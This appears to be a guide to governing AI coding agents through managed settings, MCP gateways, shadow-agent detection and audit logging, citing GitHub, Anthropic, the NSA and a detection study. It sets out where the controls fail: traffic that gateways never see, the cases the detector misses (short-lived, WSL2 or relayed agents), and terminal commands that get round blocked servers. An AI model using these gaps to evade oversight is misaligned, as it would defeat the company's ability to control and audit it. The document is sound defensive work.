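Copilot reads its managed settings from a file in one of the company's private repositories. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026), Copilot fetches the file whenever a user signs in and refreshes it hourly. Since August 2026, the file can include server allowlists and denylists, which the Copilot app, Copilot CLI and VS Code enforce. If Copilot can't interpret an entry, it defaults to blocking. In VS Code, the allowlist also overrides the company's registry, a catalogue where users look for servers, so a server in the registry may still be blocked.

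In the cloud, Copilot's lists cover servers from user and repository settings but not those that a repository defines in a custom agent profile, a file describing a specialised agent. GitHub suggests using the cloud agent's firewall to block the domains that the uncovered servers need to start.

### Fixing when the agent must ask

In June 2026, GitHub added its first managed control, which lets administrators stop users from skipping all approval prompts. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) describes it for Copilot CLI and VS Code, and GitHub extended it to the Copilot app in July. The control doesn't affect Copilot's cloud agent, which has no user to prompt. Assisted permissions, where a model judges each call, remain available unless the administrator turns them off separately. Administrators can choose the mode in which new sessions start,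 but users can switch to any other permitted mode.

Administrators can write rules that deny particular actions, allow them or ask for approval. A managed "ask" rule requires a new approval each time, even if the user has saved an approval or turned on bypass mode. Such a rule would suit a tool for deleting issues, but GitHub lists rules only for shell commands, reading files, editing files and network addresses, not for individual MCP tools. Administrators can also require a sandbox that Copilot users would otherwise have to set up themselves, and it covers local MCP servers.

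PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml* explains that Claude Code administrators can also control the permission modes and prevent users and projects from writing their own permission rules. This restriction doesn't cover the server allowlist, which needs a separate one.

Managed settings apply only to software that reads them. VS Code can run Claude and Codex as well as Copilot, but Claude and Codex cannot enforce Copilot's managed settings. According to Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*, VS Code therefore disables those two agents by default wherever such settings are in force. An administrator can make an exception, but the exempted agent runs without Copilot's managed rules on permissions, sandboxes, servers and plugins.

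### Gateways and what they miss

A gateway is a service between a company's assistants and the remote servers they use. It receives each tool call and either passes it on or refuses it. Its rules apply to every assistant whose calls go through it, including those with no managed settings.

Before July 2026, MCP made gateways awkward to build. An application opened a session with a server, and its later requests referred back to that session. The gateway also had to open each message to find out which tool the model was calling. Now requests don't depend on a session, and each has two labels in its header, the part of a web request that routing equipment reads. "Mcp-Method" gives the type of request and "Mcp-Name" gives the tool. If the developer's agent tries to delete an issue, the gateway can read "tools/call" and the name of the deletion tool, and block the call. As InfoQ's *MCP Goes Stateless*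 (2026) points out, the gateway can also limit and count calls without opening the messages.

A gateway can't decide every case from the labels alone. Tigera's *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways* notes that they don't identify the caller, determine whether to allow the call, or keep a record of it. The caller's identity is in the access token, which the gateway has to check separately. The labels also leave out the call's inputs. Posting to an internal project and posting to one that customers can read are calls to the same tool, so a gateway can tell them apart only by opening the message. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the labels as copies of what is in the message, so a gateway that relies on them needs somebody to check that the two match.

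A gateway also can't stop traffic that never reaches it:

- A local server normally exchanges messages with the application inside the laptop, so the gateway never receives a call to the developer's file-reading server.
- A terminal command can use the tracker's ordinary web interface. Even if the company's network carries that request, it isn't an MCP call and has no tool name.
- Claude's custom connectors send their requests from Anthropic's cloud, outside the company's network.
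- An employee at home may connect to a remote server directly, unless the company forces her laptop's traffic through the gateway.

The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), recommends sending outgoing connections, including ordinary web requests and MCP calls, through a filtering proxy that permits only specific addresses. The agency is more cautious about proxies that interpret MCP itself, which it describes as limited and still maturing. It published the guidance before the July release made MCP easier for them to interpret.

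### Finding agents that nobody approved

An employee can also write her own agent in a few dozen lines of code, and it won't read any managed settings. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested whether a company can find such agents on its Windows machines. They built Agent Detector, an open-source program meant to scan each laptop every hour. It looks for processes connected to known AI services and checks whether those processes run commands. It also looks for installed AI tools and their configuration files, but doesn't read prompts or conversations.

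Canale and Soulis argue that a program's behaviour isn't enough to identify an agent. A script that keeps a web connection open and runs commands may be following a language model's instructions, or it may be installing software. To test this, they wrote 12 synthetic agents and chose nine harmless workloads. Three were "behavioural twins", which ran the same scripts as agents but connected to ordinary services such as a package index, and the rest were mostly routine developer tasks. They ran everything five times on one workstation and compared Agent Detector with three simpler methods. The table counts a program as flagged if the method flagged it in most of the runs.

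| Method | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Match the names of known AI programs | 0 | 0 |
| Flag a script that has a web connection and runs commands | 9 | 4 |
| Flag any process that has a web connection and runs commands | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

The two behavioural rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary software installation, which supports the argument. Agent Detector's perfect score is less informative because Canale and Soulis had already corrected the program after it made mistakes on five of these 21 cases. It also caught two of the agents in only three out of five runs, and they scanned within seconds of each agent's start, when it is easiest to find.

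The scanning program found an agent that worked in short bursts in 15 of 40 scans run at random moments. Many AI services share network addresses with unrelated websites, so the program identifies these services from Windows' record of recently visited names. In the tests, that record lasted less than five minutes, so an hourly scan will usually miss an agent that opened its connection earlier and kept it open. The program also missed an agent that ran for only five seconds, one running inside WSL2 and one that reached its model through an unlisted relay.

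A more basic gap, which Canale and Soulis acknowledge, is that its inventory of MCP servers misses those declared inside projects. The catalogue covers configuration files in the user's profile but not project files such as .mcp.json, which one colleague can share with a whole team. The program can still recognise a running server from its start command, as it did in every run of one test, but a company that wants a full list would also have to search its repositories. That list could be long. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor that looked at almost 10,000 developer environments and found MCP servers on the machines of 50.8% of the developers.

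When Agent Detector finds an agent, it shows the user a notice with the company's policy, records that she accepted it, and shows the notice again at the next scan if the agent is still there. It never blocks anything. Canale and Soulis argue that most people with unapproved agents mean well, and that blocking drives them to personal devices, where the company can't detect the agents. This is plausible, but no employees took part in the study, so it doesn't show how people respond. An hourly notice could easily become another prompt that people dismiss without reading, a risk the researchers acknowledge.

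### Showing who authorised an action

Suppose an issue disappears from the tracker and the developer's manager wants to know why. The tracker's log shows that the developer's account deleted it, but not whether she asked for the deletion, whether the model misread her request, or why nothing stopped the call. Several parties each hold part of that information.

| What the manager needs to know | Who can record it |
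|---|---|
| Who gave the agent the task, and in what words | The assistant application |
| Whether a click, a saved rule, a classifier or a company rule let the call run | The assistant application |
| What the company's policy was at that moment | The administrator |
| Which tool the agent called, and with what inputs | The application, a gateway or the service |
| Which account the service accepted, and what changed | The service |

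These records also need a common identifier for the request. Without one, an investigator has to match them by time, which is unreliable if several agents were working under the same account. The NSA recommends logging every tool and model call with its exact inputs and the identities involved. It also recommends logging a hash of the result where feasible, so investigators can later check whether a saved copy matches the original.

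In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol maintainers deprecated MCP's logging feature, which let a server send log messages to the application. It will keep working for at least twelve months. The Agentic AI Foundation points developers instead to a program's ordinary error output or to OpenTelemetry, a general standard for collecting records from software. Little accountability is lost, because the old feature carried only what a server's author chose to report and couldn't show what the user had approved. General tools also let a company put agent records alongside those from its other systems. But adopting OpenTelemetry doesn't oblige anyone to record an approval.

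In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, an article published by the privacy association IAPP in September 2026, Duraphe argues that this remains a serious weakness. He credits the July release with letting companies decide centrally which agents may reach which systems, through Enterprise-Managed Authorization, but the protocol has no built-in standard for tracing or logging. He writes that most companies assume they could find out what an agent did and who authorised it, until an incident forces them to look. According to Tigera, the July release did standardise how to pass along a trace identifier, which could link the records in the table. That helps only if each party keeps its record.

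The products can keep some of these records, but companies have to turn this on. Claude Code can send usage records to a company's OpenTelemetry collector, and includes the names of servers and tools if an administrator turns on an extra option. Copilot has separate settings for the user's identity, prompts, responses, tool inputs, tool results and detailed policy information, all off by default. If only identity is turned on, the company learns whose agent was running and on which machine, but not, for example, which issue it deleted. If all the settings are on, the records can include source code, customers' data and passwords, which the company then has to protect too.

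Keeping detailed records also means monitoring employees. Canale and Soulis note that even an hourly record of which AI tools are active produces a timeline of when a person works with an agent. In France, an employer must tell staff about such a system in advance and, if it has at least 50 employees, consult the works council. A sensible compromise for most companies is probably to record identity, tool names and approvals for every call, and full inputs only for tools that change something important.

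### Recommendations from the NSA and the Coalition for Secure AI

The NSA's guidance, from May 2026, starts from the view that organisations can't rely on the protocol's own suggestions and must add controls around it. Apart from logging and the outgoing proxy, its main recommendations are:

- Choose servers that somebody still maintains, and review their code where possible.
- Keep tools that handle sensitive data separate from those that handle public data, and prefer a local server for private data.
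- Check the inputs to every call, and treat every tool's output as untrusted.
- Use the operating system to limit which files and networks each tool can reach.
- Sign messages and give them an expiry time, so that nobody can alter them or send them again later.
- Keep an inventory of agents and tools with their versions, and scan the network regularly for unauthorised servers.

A company can start an inventory by itself, but signing is harder because outside services have to support it too. Network scans can find servers that accept connections from other machines, but not local servers that communicate only with the application that started them, so a company also needs to search its laptops.

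The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), which the industry group's governing board approved on 8 January, sorts nearly forty threats into twelve categories and lists controls for each. The controls include giving agents their own identities, delegating limited access to them, isolating tools, verifying that servers are genuine, and managing servers throughout their lifecycle. Logging is the main control for "invisible agent activity". The coalition addresses unauthorised "shadow" servers with integrity checks, network isolation and governance.

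The coalition is sceptical of relying on either the user or the model. It lists approval fatigue among the threats and proposes better-designed tools and interfaces to address it. It also warns developers against building a very powerful tool on the assumption that the model will use it correctly, partly because someone may later replace the model with a weaker one. A company could do this by changing the default model for all its staff.

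*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes a stricter check before an assistant uses a server. The server's operator would publish a signed statement of how sensitive the data it handles may be. The assistant would check the signature against a list of keys the company trusts, allow only the tools the company had approved for that server, and record each decision in a log that reveals tampering. None of this changes MCP's messages. Metere's company, Enclawed, already uses the system in its own software, but it is only proposed as an MCP extension. Much of its value depends on other companies signing such statements. Google doesn't sign one for its Gmail server, so Enclawed relies on its own list of approved tools there. Metere also states that the check doesn't stop an approved server from misusing an approved tool, or inspect the data that passes through.

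### When one policy reaches everyone

Central control has an advantage over individual settings. A developer who carefully checks posts in one Copilot session may forget that another session runs without prompts. A managed rule still applies when she forgets, and it also covers colleagues who would have turned the prompts off.

Mistakes spread just as widely. Copilot refreshes its settings hourly, so a bad rule can reach every signed-in user within about an hour, as can a correction. A rule may also affect more than the administrator expects. Once a company has any managed permission rule for Copilot, every supported action that no rule covers needs approval by default, so a rule meant to block one dangerous command can produce many new prompts about harmless ones. In VS Code, a company that only wants to collect usage records may unintentionally disable Claude and Codex.

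A software update can change how a company's policy is enforced even if nobody edits the policy. Before version 2.1.259, Claude Code checked the servers in managed-mcp.json against the company's allowlist, and some administrators may have relied on that check to block certain servers. Newer versions skip it for most servers in the file. Anthropic warns that servers the allowlist had blocked will start loading after the update "with no prompt or notice" unless the administrator blocks them another way. Two teams can also interfere with each other if they deliver managed settings by different routes. According to Anthropic, Claude Code by default uses one source and ignores the other, though a few settings, such as the lock on the server allowlist, apply from any source.

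Testing helps with all of these. Microsoft advises administrators to try one permitted task and one harmless action that the policy should block in each type of session their developers use. It also advises them to check what actually ran instead of trusting the agent's answer. GitHub (2026) lets a company configure some settings separately for individual teams, so a small group could try a change first. GitHub recommends regularly reviewing who can edit policies and monitoring the audit log to catch unintended changes.

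The employee using the agent may know none of this. Anthropic says that when an allowlist or denylist blocks a server, Claude Code hides it from the user's server list without indicating that policy is the reason. The developer may think the tracker's server is broken and tell the agent to reach the tracker with a terminal command, which neither list covers. Anthropic asks administrators to tell users what they have blocked. VS Code has a command that shows which policies are in force and where they came from, but a user who wants to know why an agent is missing still has to ask her IT department. A message naming the policy and a person to contact would be better. Copilot CLI can already link to a help page if the company provides one.

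She may also not know what the company has allowed. If a managed rule lets her agent delete issues without asking for her approval, the tracker's log still lists the deletion under her name. She would need the company's record of that rule to show that she never approved it.
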